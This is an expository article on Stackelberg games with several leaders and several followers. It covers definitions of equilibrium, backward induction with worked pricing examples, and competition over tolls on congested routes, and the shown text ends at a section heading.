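# Stackelberg equilibria with several leaders and several followers: existence, backward induction and computational hardness

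## What is a game with several leaders and several followers?

A game with several leaders and several followers models competition in two stages. The leaders move first, simultaneously. The followers see the leaders' moves and then move simultaneously themselves. Typically the leaders are sellers who set prices or quantities, and the followers are buyers or smaller firms. Each leader must consider its rivals' choices and how the followers will respond to all the leaders' choices together. Economists and operations researchers use these games to study electricity markets, telecommunications and network pricing.

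The model combines an idea from Heinrich von Stackelberg with one from John Nash. In 1934 Stackelberg, a German economist, described a market in which two firms sell the same good and one of them fixes its output before the other. Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019), in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, solve this case for a market price of a − bQ, where Q is total output, and a cost of c per unit for both firms. If the leader produces q₁, the follower's best reply is (a − bq₁ − c)/(2b), or zero if that is negative. The leader accounts for this reply when maximizing its own profit, and produces (a − c)/(2b). The follower then produces half as much.

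In 1950, Nash defined an equilibrium for games in which players move at the same time. A list of choices, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A game with several leaders and several followers combines two such games. The leaders play the first among themselves, knowing that their choices will determine the game the followers then play.

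### The response map

Each leader i picks xᵢ from a set Xᵢ. The profile x = (x₁, x₂, …) lists all the leaders' choices, and x₋ᵢ lists the choices of every leader except i. Once x is fixed, the followers face an ordinary Nash game. Their joint response y is an equilibrium of that game if each follower's part of y is best for that follower, given x and what the other followers do. The response map takes x to S(x), the set of all follower equilibria at x, which may contain one equilibrium, several or none. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) treats this set as the best response of the followers as a group.

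Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games*, compute the map for firms that choose quantities. In their model with two leaders and two followers, the market price is 20 minus total output, and producing q costs q²/2. If the leaders together produce X, each follower produces (20 − X)/4, or nothing if X exceeds 20. Here S(x) has exactly one element for every x.

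A leader can now write its profit as a function of the leaders' choices alone. This function is its reduced payoff. Suppose leader 2 produces 4. If leader 1 produces q, the followers together produce (16 − q)/2, the price is 8 − q/2, and leader 1 earns 8q − q², which is largest at q = 4. The leaders are alike, so 4 is also leader 2's best choice when leader 1 produces 4, and neither gains by changing its output. In equilibrium the leaders produce 4 each, the followers produce 3 each, and the price is 6.

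Moving first is worth less here than in Stackelberg's duopoly. Leading is still better than following, since each leader earns 16 and each follower 13.5. But if all four firms moved at once, each would produce 10/3 and earn about 16.7. The leaders earn slightly less than that because each expands its output to make the followers produce less, and the rival leader does the same.

### Two definitions of equilibrium

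Game theorists define the solution as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It consists of a leader profile x* and a response rule y(·) that picks one element y(x) of S(x) for every possible x. If uᵢ is leader i's payoff, the condition is that for every leader i and every alternative xᵢ in Xᵢ,

uᵢ(x*, y(x*)) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ, y(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ)).

The left side is leader i's payoff if it keeps its strategy, and the right side is its payoff if it alone deviates and the followers then adjust.

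The rule has to cover every x, including profiles the leaders never choose, because a leader can't evaluate a deviation without knowing how the followers would respond. The rule must also select a response in S(x) for every x, which excludes empty threats. In the quantity game, a follower might threaten to flood the market unless the leaders restrict their output, but no admissible rule includes this response because it would also hurt the follower once the leaders had moved. All the leaders share one rule, so two leaders who consider the same profile x expect the same response. Caruso and colleagues state the one-leader version, in which the follower's strategy is a function from leader actions to follower actions. The condition above adds Nash's requirement among the leaders.

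The optimisation literature usually starts elsewhere. There, each leader i solves a problem with two unknowns, its own choice xᵢ and a conjecture yᵢ about what the followers will do:

maximise uᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ, yᵢ), with xᵢ in Xᵢ and yᵢ in S(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ).

Kulkarni and Shanbhag explain that the conjecture counts as a decision because, when the followers have several equilibria, a leader's best xᵢ depends on which one that leader expects. An equilibrium of the game is then a profile of choices and conjectures that solves every leader's problem at once. Kapron and Samieefar (2024) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* that, with two leaders, both conjectures must lie in S(x*) but need not be equal.

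This freedom can change which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge any price from 0 to 10, and one buyer must buy a single unit and chooses the cheaper seller. At equal prices the buyer is indifferent, so S(x) has two elements. Under the optimisation definition, both sellers charging 10 is an equilibrium, because each conjectures that the buyer will choose it, expects to earn 10, and cannot expect more at any other price. The same reasoning supports every common price down to zero. But the buyer takes only one unit, so one seller's conjecture must be wrong.

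Under a common response rule, these are no longer equilibria. If both sellers charge the same positive price, the rule sends the buyer to one seller, and the other earns nothing and would gain by undercutting. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller would gain by charging slightly more. The only subgame-perfect outcome is therefore that both sellers charge zero.

Kapron and Samieefar mention a variant that requires the leaders' conjectures to agree, which is enough to fix the problem. If every leader conjectures the same y*, then no leader can gain by deviating, whichever follower equilibrium comes after the deviation. So any response rule with y(x*) = y* makes x* subgame-perfect. The converse fails. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a leader may choose not to deviate because the followers would respond with an equilibrium that is bad for that leader, whereas the optimisation definition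 lets the leader count on a better one.

When S(x) has a single element for every x, the two definitions coincide. Call that element y(x). The constraint on the conjecture then leaves no choice: yᵢ has to equal y(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ). Substituting it, leader i maximises

uᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ, y(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ)),

and to say that x*ᵢ maximises this expression is to state the subgame-perfect inequality again. Either way, the leaders are playing an ordinary one-stage Nash game in their reduced payoffs. *A method for multi-leader-multi-follower games by smoothing the followers' response function* (2023) relies on exactly this reduction, and a good deal of applied work arranges its assumptions so that the followers' equilibrium is unique.

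### Optimistic and pessimistic leaders

When the followers have more than one equilibrium, a leader must make an assumption about which one they will play. Hu and Fukushima (2015), in *Multi-Leader-Follower Games*, define the two extremes. An optimistic leader values a profile x by the equilibrium in S(x) that is best for that leader, and a pessimistic leader values it by the worst. Each chooses xᵢ to maximise that value, so the optimistic leader solves a "max–max" problem and the pessimistic leader a "max–min" problem. The optimisation definition above is optimistic, because a leader who chooses its own conjecture will choose the most favourable one.

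An example from Caruso and colleagues shows how the two attitudes differ. A leader chooses T or B, and then a follower who is indifferent between Q and R chooses one of them. Depending on the follower's choice, the leader's cost is 2 or 3 after T, and 1 or 4 after B. An optimistic leader picks B, hoping for a cost of 1, while a pessimistic leader picks T, which guarantees a cost of at most 3. Either choice can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the definition does not restrict how the follower breaks ties. Between these extremes, a leader may attach probabilities to the follower's possible responses and minimise the expected cost. Older papers use the term "strong" Stackelberg solution for the optimistic case and "weak" for the pessimistic one.

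Optimism is a fairly mild assumption when there is only one follower. Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues (2019), in *When Nash Meets Stackelberg*, observe that the leader could sway an indifferent follower with an arbitrarily small incentive. They add that the assumption can be strong when several followers have several equilibria. A group of followers is harder to sway, since each may strictly prefer to keep its current strategy as long as the others keep theirs.

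*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) gives an example in which optimism leads to a large loss. One leader faces two followers and loses whatever they gain. One of the leader's actions leaves the followers with two equilibria, the first worth 1 to each follower and the second worth 100 to each. An optimistic leader takes this action and expects to lose 2, but both followers prefer the second equilibrium, and the leader loses 200. A different action would have limited the loss to 6.

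Another difficulty is that optimistic leaders may have incompatible hopes, as in the example of the two sellers. Hu and Fukushima note that each leader may select a different follower equilibrium, and that this problem disappears when S(x) is always a single point.

### Shared and separate followers

Followers are shared if they respond to all the leaders, like buyers who compare every seller's price or the small firms in the quantity game. Followers are separate if each responds to only one leader. Carvalho and colleagues study separate followers, with international energy trade in mind. Each country's regulator is a leader that taxes and caps its own energy producers. The producers compete at home under those rules, and the countries trade with one another. The followers of one leader may also face joint constraints, as in *A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games*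 (2024).

When each leader has its own followers, the response map splits into separate maps S₁(x₁), S₂(x₂) and so on, one for each leader. Leader i's feasible pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) do not depend on its rivals' choices, and the leaders affect each other only through their payoffs. Their conjectures cannot contradict one another because they concern different groups of followers. When leaders share followers, a rival's new price changes which responses leader i can expect, so both the leaders' constraints and their payoffs depend on their rivals' choices.

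Separate followers are a special case of the general response map, so a proof that a task is hard with separate followers also applies to the general model. But a method that works with separate followers may fail when the followers are shared.

### Bilevel programs, MPECs and EPECs

A bilevel program is an optimisation problem that has another optimisation problem among its constraints. Stackelberg's leader solves a bilevel program, because the follower maximises its own profit and this constrains what the leader can achieve.

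If there are several followers, the constraint is an equilibrium instead of a single optimum, and the leader's problem becomes a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints (MPEC). In practice, modellers replace each follower's problem with its optimality conditions, as Hu and Fukushima do when each follower's problem is smooth and convex. These often take the form of a complementarity condition, which requires two quantities to be non-negative and at least one of them to be zero. For a follower in the quantity game, the two quantities are its output and the loss it would make on a little extra output. The follower either produces until more output brings no gain, or produces nothing because even the first bit would lose money.

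When there are several leaders, each one solves an MPEC that takes the other leaders' choices as parameters. Finding a profile that solves all these MPECs at once is called an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints, or EPEC. The same structure also has other names. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan use "bilevel Nash equilibrium problem" for one Nash problem placed above another in *A Local Variation Method for Bilevel Nash Equilibrium Problems*.

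### Where the model came from

Aussel and Svensson (2020), in *A Short State of the Art on Multi-Leader-Follower Games*, find such models in Stackelberg's 1934 book but regard the theory and numerical methods as recent. Kulkarni and Shanbhag credit Koji Okuguchi with touching on several leaders in a 1976 study of oligopoly, and Hanif Sherali with one of the first full models, in 1984. Sherali's leaders and followers all produce the same good, as in the quantity game above. Each leader knows the followers' reaction curve, which gives the followers' total output for any total output of the leaders.

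Electricity then became the main application, as many countries broke up their power monopolies. Hu and Fukushima describe a model in which generating firms are the leaders and submit bids, and the system operator that clears the market is the only follower. Other models cover forward contracts, where firms sell power in advance and later compete in the spot market, so the same firms are first leaders and then followers. In telecommunications, Victor DeMiguel and Huifu Xu modelled established companies that must commit to quantities before they know demand, while newer companies with spare capacity wait until they know it. Research on network pricing developed mostly around models with one leader, in which an operator sets tolls and travellers then choose their routes.

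### What the model takes for granted

Leaders must be able to commit, so a seller who posts a price and then haggles is not a leader in this sense. In the quantity game, once the followers have settled on 3 units each, either leader would rather produce 10/3 units than 4. This is an equilibrium only because the leaders can no longer change their output.

Followers must also see the leaders' choices before they respond. If they cannot, those choices have no influence on them, and all players in effect move at once.

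The last assumption is that payoffs are common knowledge, so each leader can work out S(x). Hu and Fukushima call this a strong assumption for many real problems. They describe a version where each leader knows only a range for the uncertain numbers and prepares for the worst case. Two leaders may then predict different responses, even if the followers' true equilibrium is unique, because each has its own estimate of the followers' payoffs.

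## How does backward induction find the equilibrium prices?

Backward induction solves a game by starting from the last move. In a pricing game, the buyers move last, so the first step is to work out what they will do at every combination of prices. The sellers can do the same calculation, so the next step is to find the prices they will choose given the buyers' responses.

### One action at a time, or one game at a time

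Backward induction is simplest when players move one after another, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between outcomes. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook from Bocconi University, gives an example in which two players take turns choosing whether to take some money or leave it. Player 1 can take 1 euro, then player 2 can take 2, player 1 can take 3 and player 2 can take 4. Taking the money ends the game and leaves the other player with nothing. Backward induction starts at the last turn and works back, and at each turn it picks the option that gives the player moving the most money. Player 2 would take the 4 euros at the last turn, so player 1 would take the 3 one turn earlier. Player 2 would therefore take the 2 euros before that, so player 1 takes 1 euro at the start.

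Ordinary backward induction doesn't work directly for sellers and buyers because the buyers move at the same time, and what is best for one depends on what the other buys. Solving the last stage therefore means finding a Nash equilibrium among the buyers, and solving the first stage means finding another among the sellers. *Sequential Games* calls the general method "case-by-case" backward induction. The method lists the equilibria that could follow each first-stage profile and selects one for every profile. With these selections fixed, the first stage becomes an ordinary simultaneous game. Each equilibrium of that game, combined with the selected last-stage equilibria, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game.

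For prices, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the buyers' equilibrium for every price vector, usually by deriving a formula.
2. Substitute this response into each seller's profit, which gives the reduced payoffs.
3. Find prices at which each seller's own price maximises its reduced payoff, given the other prices. Setting derivatives to zero usually produces a candidate.
4. Check the candidate. A zero derivative says nothing about large price changes, and the formula from step 1 may no longer hold once a buyer stops buying from one of the sellers. Economists call such a point a corner.

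### Two sellers and two buyers

Suppose two sellers with no costs post prices p₁ and p₂. Two buyers see both prices and decide how much to buy from each seller. If buyer j takes q₁ⱼ from seller 1 and q₂ⱼ from seller 2, its payoff is

10(q₁ⱼ + q₂ⱼ) − ½(q₁ⱼ² + q₂ⱼ²) − q₁ⱼq₂ⱼ − p₁q₁ⱼ − p₂q₂ⱼ − ⅓q₁ⱼQ₁ − ⅓q₂ⱼQ₂,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the sellers' total sales. The terms before the prices depend only on the buyer's total purchase, so the buyer regards the two products as interchangeable. The last two terms are a crowding cost. The more a seller sells, the less each unit from that seller is worth, as when a busy supplier delivers late. Crowding gives buyers a reason to use both sellers, and it makes each buyer's best purchase depend on the other's.

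*The Impact of Network Topology and Market Structure on Pricing* (Chen, Zenou and Zhou, 2022) studies a more general model of this kind, with any number of firms and a network of consumers. Consumers in that model benefit from one another's purchases, but the paper notes that similar techniques work when the effect is negative, as it is here.

To find the buyers' response, consider what buyer 1 gains from a little more of seller 1's product:

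10 − p₁ − (q₁₁ + q₂₁) − ⅓(2q₁₁ + q₁₂).

Here q₁₁ counts twice in the crowding term because the buyer's own purchases add to the crowding it suffers. If the buyer purchases a positive amount, this gain must be zero. The same holds for the other buyer and the other product. The buyers are alike and, as shown below, must buy the same amounts in equilibrium. Call these x from seller 1 and y from seller 2. The conditions become

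2x + y = 10 − p₁ and x + 2y = 10 − p₂,

and their solution is x = (10 − 2p₁ + p₂)/3 and y = (10 − 2p₂ + p₁)/3.

If seller 1 raises its price by 1, each buyer therefore buys ⅔ less from seller 1 and ⅓ more from seller 2. If the other buyer's purchases were fixed, a buyer would cut its purchase from seller 1 by 15/16. The actual cut is smaller because the other buyer also buys less from seller 1, which reduces crowding there. A seller who looked at one buyer in isolation would therefore overestimate the drop in sales.

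The formulas stop making sense when x or y turns negative. The full response map has four cases:

| Prices | Each buyer takes from seller 1 | Each buyer takes from seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2p₁ < 10 + p₂ and 2p₂ < 10 + p₁ | (10 − 2p₁ + p₂)/3 | (10 − 2p₂ + p₁)/3 |
| p₁ < 10 and 2p₂ ≥ 10 + p₁ | (10 − p₁)/2 | 0 |
| p₂ < 10 and 2p₁ ≥ 10 + p₂ | 0 | (10 − p₂)/2 |
| both prices at least 10 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the buyers have only one equilibrium

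Suppose the buyers had two equilibria, q and r, at the same prices. At q, no buyer can gain by moving a little way towards r, and at r, no buyer can gain by moving a little way towards q. Each of these statements is an inequality about marginal payoffs. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves uniqueness in another game by adding such inequalities over all the players. In the present example, if dᵢⱼ is the difference between q and r in what buyer j takes from seller i, the sum is

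(d₁₁ + d₂₁)² + (d₁₂ + d₂₂)² + ⅓[d₁₁² + d₁₂² + (d₁₁ + d₁₂)²] + ⅓[d₂₁² + d₂₂² + (d₂₁ + d₂₂)²] ≤ 0.

A sum of squares can't be negative, so every difference is zero and q and r are the same. The argument also covers corners, because the inequalities hold even for a buyer who takes nothing from one seller. Identical buyers behave alike because swapping two of them gives another equilibrium, which must be the same one since the equilibrium is unique.

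The proof is a special case of a theorem Rosen published in 1965. As *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (2009) explains, the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium for players with concave payoffs under a condition called diagonal strict concavity. Rosen allows a different positive weight on each player's marginal payoff, but equal weights are enough here.

A potential function gives the same result and also shows that the equilibrium exists. This is a single function whose change equals the change in a buyer's own payoff whenever that buyer alone changes its purchases. In the example it is

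(10 − p₁)Q₁ + (10 − p₂)Q₂ − ½(q₁₁ + q₂₁)² − ½(q₁₂ + q₂₂)² − ⅓(q₁₁² + q₁₁q₁₂ + q₁₂²) − ⅓(q₂₁² + q₂₁q₂₂ + q₂₂²).

The function is strictly concave and falls without limit as purchases grow, so it has exactly one maximum. The purchases at that maximum are the buyers' equilibrium. *Multi-market Oligopoly of Equal Capacity* (2020) also uses a strictly concave potential to show that competing firms have a single equilibrium.

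### The sellers' prices

Seller 1 sells x to each of two buyers, so while both sellers have customers its reduced payoff is

⅔p₁(10 − 2p₁ + p₂).

Seller 1 earns the most at p₁ = (10 + p₂)/4. By the same calculation, seller 2's best price is (10 + p₁)/4. Both conditions hold only when both prices are 10/3. Each buyer then buys 20/9 units from each seller, and each seller earns 400/27, about 14.8.

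The argument so far rules out only deviations that leave both sellers with customers. With p₂ fixed at 10/3, seller 1 would need a price of −10/3 or lower to take all of seller 2's customers, which means paying people to buy. At 20/3 or above, it sells nothing. In between, its profit is (4/3)p₁(20/3 − p₁), a parabola that peaks at p₁ = 10/3, so no deviation increases its profit.

There could still be another equilibrium at a corner. To rule this out, seller 1's best price has to be worked out for every p₂, using the whole response map:

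- If p₂ is at most 50/7 (about 7.14), the best price is (10 + p₂)/4.
- If p₂ is between 50/7 and 7.5, the best price is 2p₂ − 10, the highest price at which seller 2 sells nothing.
- If p₂ is above 7.5, the best price is 5, which is what seller 1 would charge without a rival.

None of these exceeds 5, so both prices are at most 5 in any equilibrium. Only the first rule applies in that range, so 10/3 is the only solution.

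The corners matter when p₂ is high. Suppose seller 2 charges 8. The first rule gives a price of 4.5 and the two-seller formula gives a profit of 27, but that formula has each buyer purchasing −½ from seller 2. Since purchases can't be negative, buyers purchase nothing from seller 2, and a price of 4.5 earns 24.75. The best price is 5, which earns 25.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium* gives the single-deviation principle. In games like this one, a strategy profile is subgame-perfect if and only if no player, at any stage and after any history, can gain by changing just the current move. It is therefore enough to check the profile one stage at a time.

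### What competition costs the sellers

If the sellers set their prices jointly, they would each charge 5 and earn 50/3, about 16.7. But when seller 2 charges 5, seller 1 can cut its price to 3.75 and earn 18.75, which leaves seller 2 with 12.5. Seller 1 gains partly by taking sales from seller 2, a loss that the sellers would consider if they set prices jointly but that a seller acting alone ignores.

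Crowding limits how far competition pushes prices down. If the crowding coefficient is any positive number c instead of ⅓, the equilibrium price is 30c/(1 + 6c), while the joint price is still 5. With c = 1, the equilibrium price is about 4.3. As c approaches zero, buyers care only about which seller is cheaper, and the equilibrium price falls towards zero, as it did for the two sellers with a single buyer.

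Chen, Zenou and Zhou (2018), in *Competitive Pricing Strategies in Social Networks*, find a similar contrast when buyers benefit from their neighbours' purchases. Two competing sellers set prices that depend on the network of buyers, and they charge better-connected buyers less. A monopolist's prices would not depend on the network, but Chen et al. call this a "knife-edge result" that relies on quadratic utility and constant marginal costs. The constant joint price in the example also relies on both assumptions.

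### Threats that buyers would not carry out

The buyers would prefer lower prices, so suppose they announce that they will buy nothing from any seller who charges more than zero. If the sellers believe this, both charge zero, and each buyer buys 10/3 units from each seller. Neither seller can gain by raising its price, since it would sell nothing, and the buyers are doing the best they can at a price of zero. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. It gives each buyer a payoff of about 29.6, compared with 13.2 when both prices are 10/3.

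It is not subgame-perfect. Suppose seller 1 charges 1 anyway. If the buyers carry out the boycott, each takes 5 from seller 2 and nothing from seller 1. Each buyer would then value a first small amount from seller 1 at 5 per unit and pay only 1 per unit, so each would want to buy from seller 1 even if the other did not. At these prices, the only equilibrium is for each buyer to take 8/3 from seller 1 and 11/3 from seller 2. Seller 1 can work this out in advance, and it prefers earning 16/3 to earning nothing.

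Nash equilibrium does not rule out the threat because the buyers never have to carry it out. Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, explains the problem with an example that Reinhard Selten published in 1965. Player 1 can end the game, which gives both players 2, or let player 2 move. Player 2 then chooses either an outcome that gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, or one that gives both players zero. Player 2 can persuade player 1 to end the game by threatening to choose zero for both. But if player 2 actually had to move, it would prefer 1 to zero.

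Subgame perfection requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could stand as a game of its own. Every price vector starts a subgame here because the buyers see all the prices. The way a model describes the moves can change which equilibria are subgame perfect. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a game in which player 1 makes two choices in a row, then rewrites it so that player 1 makes both at once. This removes the smaller subgame, and an equilibrium that was not subgame perfect becomes so.

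The threat would work if the buyers could commit to it, for example by signing an enforceable boycott agreement before the sellers set prices. But that would be a different game, with the buyers as leaders.

### Where the procedure can break

For some prices the buyers may have no equilibrium. Suppose there is a single seller and crowding is a benefit instead of a cost. Each of the two buyers wants 10 − p units, plus 1 more for every unit the other buys. At any price p below 10, each buyer would want more than the other has, so no pair of purchases would be an equilibrium. *Optimal Pricing in Networks with Externalities* (2011) excludes this case by assumption, because otherwise consumers might increase their usage without limit at any price.

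An equilibrium may also not exist when purchases are limited. If one buyer wants to use the same seller as the other, who wants to use a different one, no pair of pure strategies is stable when prices are close. *Sequential Games* notes that if even one second-stage game has no pure equilibrium, the whole game has no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium. This holds even if no seller would ever choose the prices that lead to that second-stage game.

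Buyers may also have several equilibria at the same prices. In *Group network effects in price competition* (2021), two firms set prices, and then each consumer chooses one firm, with a payoff that depends on who else chooses it. Suppose each of ten consumers values a firm at 1 per customer, counting itself. If everyone uses firm A, a consumer who switches alone to firm B loses 9 in value. So "everyone uses A" and "everyone uses B" are both equilibria whenever the prices differ by no more than 9.

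The procedure then has to be repeated for each possible selection. If each of the two sellers chose from 100 prices, there would be 10,000 buyers' games, and with two equilibria in each there would be 2^10,000 selections. The selection can determine whether the first stage has a pure equilibrium. *Sequential Games* gives a two-stage game whose second stage has two equilibria. The first stage has no pure equilibrium if the players expect one of them, and exactly one if they expect the other.

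Many models specify how buyers break ties, because otherwise a seller's revenue has no definite value when the buyer is indifferent. *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods* (Babaioff, Grofman and colleagues, 2026) substitutes the buyer's response into the payoffs of two sellers, Alice, who moves first, and Bob. The buyer breaks ties in favour of Bob's revenue, and then in favour of Alice's. Suppose the sellers post simple prices and the buyer values Alice's good at a and Bob's at a smaller amount b. Alice can then charge a − b. Bob can match that offer only by charging zero, which earns him nothing even if he makes the sale, so the buyer chooses Alice. If Alice charged any more, Bob could match her offer at a positive price and would win the tie.

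Even when the buyers have a single equilibrium, a seller's reduced payoff usually has a kink wherever a buyer starts or stops buying. In the main example, if seller 2 charges 7.2, seller 1's best price is 4.4, the price at which seller 2 loses its last sales. Seller 1's profit rises at a rate of 1.2 just below that price and falls at a rate of about 0.27 just above it. The derivative changes sign without ever being zero, so a search for a zero derivative would miss the best price.

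A kink in the other direction can create two peaks in profit. Suppose a single seller with no costs faces one buyer who wants 10 − p units and another who wants 4 − p. Below a price of 4, the seller serves both buyers and earns at most 24.5, by charging 3.5. Above 4, it serves only the first buyer and can earn 25 by charging 5. At 3.5, the derivative of profit is zero and small price changes reduce profit, but raising the price to 5 increases it. When several sellers compete, a change in a rival's price can change which peak is higher, making a seller's best price jump.

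Finally, the buyers' response may have no formula. Even with quadratic payoffs, the formula depends on who buys from whom. *Optimal Pricing in Networks with Externalities* describes its equilibrium in terms of the subset of consumers who purchase anything, which changes with the prices. With other payoffs, there may be no closed formula for any subset. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) shows that with such payoffs the monopolist's price generally depends on the network, and uses an online learning method to find it. Without a formula, an analyst can still compute the buyers' equilibrium numerically, one price vector at a time. But this gives the reduced payoff only at the prices tried, and a more profitable price may lie elsewhere.

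## What happens when competing sellers price routes that become congested?

Roads, bridges and data links slow down as more people use them. When several owners charge for parallel routes, each user weighs the toll against the delay, which depends on what everyone else chooses. The owners are the leaders, and the users are the followers they share. The main difference from the example with two buyers is that there are so many users that no single one noticeably affects the delay.

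Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2007) give the standard analysis in *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets*. They look for subgame-perfect equilibria in tolls and ask how much of the possible benefit from travel the equilibrium delivers.

### How users choose between routes

Suppose one unit of traffic can use any of several parallel links. Link i has toll pᵢ, and when it carries traffic xᵢ, its delay is lᵢ(xᵢ), measured in money. Every user values the trip at R and can stay at home.

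The users' equilibrium is named after John Glen Wardrop, a transport analyst who described it in 1952. In this equilibrium, all links in use have the same total cost lᵢ(xᵢ) + pᵢ, and no unused link has a lower total cost. This common cost is at most R, and if it is below R, everyone travels. No user can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium for very small players.

The users' game has a potential function, as the two buyers' game did. Equilibrium traffic maximises

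Σᵢ [(R − pᵢ)xᵢ − ∫₀^{xᵢ} lᵢ(z) dz],

subject to total traffic of at most 1. If every delay function is strictly increasing, the maximum is unique, so the response map gives one traffic pattern for each set of tolls. The integral is smaller than the total delay xᵢlᵢ(xᵢ) because users ignore the delay they cause to others. Traffic on free roads is therefore often inefficient.

### The toll formula

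Take two links with different owners, and suppose everyone travels and both links carry traffic. The two links must then cost users the same, so the highest toll at which owner 1 can attract traffic x₁ is

p₁ = p₂ + l₂(1 − x₁) − l₁(x₁).

Owner 1's reduced payoff is x₁ times this toll. Choosing a toll is equivalent to choosing x₁, and setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives

p₁ = x₁(l₁′ + l₂′),

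where l₁′ and l₂′ are the slopes of the delay functions at the equilibrium traffic. Similarly, p₂ = x₂(l₁′ + l₂′). Both slopes matter because a user who moves to link 1 makes link 1 slower and link 2 faster. Owner 1 must cut its toll by enough to offset both changes.

*Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* (Harks, Schröder and Vermeulen, 2018) derives the version for any number of links. It replaces l₂′ with 1/Σ(1/lⱼ′), with the sum taken over the rival links. This term shrinks as rivals are added, because users who leave link 1 spread over more links and slow each one less.

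### A worked example

Suppose link 1 has no delay, link 2 has a delay of 1.5x₂, and R = 1. The formula gives p₁ = 1.5x₁ and p₂ = 1.5x₂. For both links to cost the same, 1.5x₁ must equal 1.5x₂ + 1.5x₂, so link 1 carries ⅔ of the traffic and link 2 carries ⅓. The tolls are 1 and 0.5, and each user's total cost is 1.

Neither owner can gain by deviating:

- **Owner 1** earns ⅔. With p₂ fixed at 0.5, a toll between 0.5 and 1 earns p₁(2 − p₁)/1.5, which rises all the way to p₁ = 1. A toll of 0.5 or less attracts everyone but earns at most 0.5, and a toll above 1 attracts no one.
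- **Owner 2** earns ⅙. With p₁ fixed at 1, it attracts (1 − p₂)/1.5 users and earns p₂(1 − p₂)/1.5, which peaks at p₂ = 0.5.

Users of link 1 are indifferent between travelling and staying at home, but in equilibrium they must all travel. If some stayed at home, owner 1 would cut its toll very slightly to win them back.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar measure efficiency by surplus, which is what the trips are worth to users minus the delay. Tolls don't count because they only move money from users to owners. In the best outcome, everyone takes link 1 and the surplus is 1. In equilibrium, a third of the users each suffer a delay of 0.5, so the surplus is 5/6. If the roads were free, users would reach the best outcome, since nobody would choose link 2.

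With these delay functions, R = 1 is the worst case. If R were 2, the tolls would stay the same and the surplus would be 11/12 of the best possible. If R were 0.8, the tolls would fall to 0.8 and 0.4, and the surplus would be 13/15 of the best possible.

### Why more competition can lower efficiency

If one company owned both links in the example, it would charge 1 on each. Everyone would use link 1, and the surplus would be 1. The company could take the whole surplus, so it would want the surplus to be as large as possible. This relies on every user having the same R. If some users valued the trip less, a single owner might price them out.

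A single owner's tolls differ between links by the difference in xᵢlᵢ′, the delay that one more user imposes on the others on the same link. The economist Arthur Pigou recommended xᵢlᵢ′ as the charge for congestion. With two owners, the toll on link 1 also contains x₁l₂′, because when owner 1 raises its toll, the users who leave slow down link 2, which makes leaving less attractive for those who remain. The toll on link 2 contains x₂l₁′ for the same reason. Unless these two additions are equal, they push traffic away from the efficient split. In the worked example, link 1 has no congestion, so its whole toll of 1 comes from x₁l₂′.

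In another of Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's examples, the delays are x₁²/3 and 2x₂/3:

| Ownership | Traffic on link 1 | Traffic on link 2 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free roads | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.179 |
| One owner (the efficient split) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.173 |
| Two owners | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.183 |

Link 1 carries too much traffic when the roads are free and too little when two competing owners set tolls. Competition here causes even more delay than having no tolls. But users may still prefer two owners to one. If R = 1, a user's toll and delay total about 0.72 with two owners and the full 1 with a single owner.

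### How large the loss can be

*Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets* proves that a pure equilibrium achieves at least 5/6 of the best possible surplus if empty links have no delay. If empty links can have delay, the bound falls to 2√2 − 2, about 0.828. Both bounds hold for any number of parallel links and any division of them among owners, and there are examples that reach each bound.

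The proof first shows that, in the worst case, one link has no delay and users are only just willing to travel. With two links, the rest is short. Set R = 1 and let d be the delay on link 2. The tolls are then 1 and 1 − d. By the toll formula, traffic is proportional to the tolls, so link 2 carries (1 − d)/(2 − d) and the lost surplus is

d(1 − d)/(2 − d).

If the delay starts at zero and is convex (its slope never falls), then d is at most x₂l₂′, the toll on link 2. So d ≤ 1 − d, which means d is at most ½. The loss is then largest at d = ½, where it is ⅙. Without this bound on d, the loss is largest at d = 2 − √2, where it is 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172.

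Entry can improve efficiency, although a market with many links can be as inefficient as a market with two. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar note that efficiency approaches 1 if the same market is copied many times. In the worked example, adding one copy is enough, because the market then has two links without delay, and their owners undercut each other until both tolls are zero.

The bounds also depend on the links being parallel. In Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's *Costs of Competition in General Networks*, a route may consist of several links with different owners, and each owner adds a markup. The guarantee then falls to ½, even if empty links have no delay.

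Users must also be able to stay at home. Harks and colleagues compare total delay with its minimum when users have to travel, which lets sellers charge high tolls. Suppose the delays on two links are x₁ and 100x₂. The equilibrium tolls are 67 and 34, and about a third of users take the slow link, although an efficient split would put only 1 in 101 there. Total delay is almost 12 times the minimum, and this ratio grows without limit as the slow link gets slower.

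### When the owners have an equilibrium

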